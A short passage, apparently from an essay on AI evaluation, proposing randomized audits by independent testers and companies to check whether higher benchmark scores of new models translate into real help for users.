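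Random audits are a good way to check. An independent tester could choose a few new models at random each year, including ones whose scores nobody doubts, and measure how much they help randomly assigned users. A company that upgrades whenever a new model scores 5 points higher could run a smaller audit by keeping some staff on the old model for a few weeks after randomly chosen upgrades.
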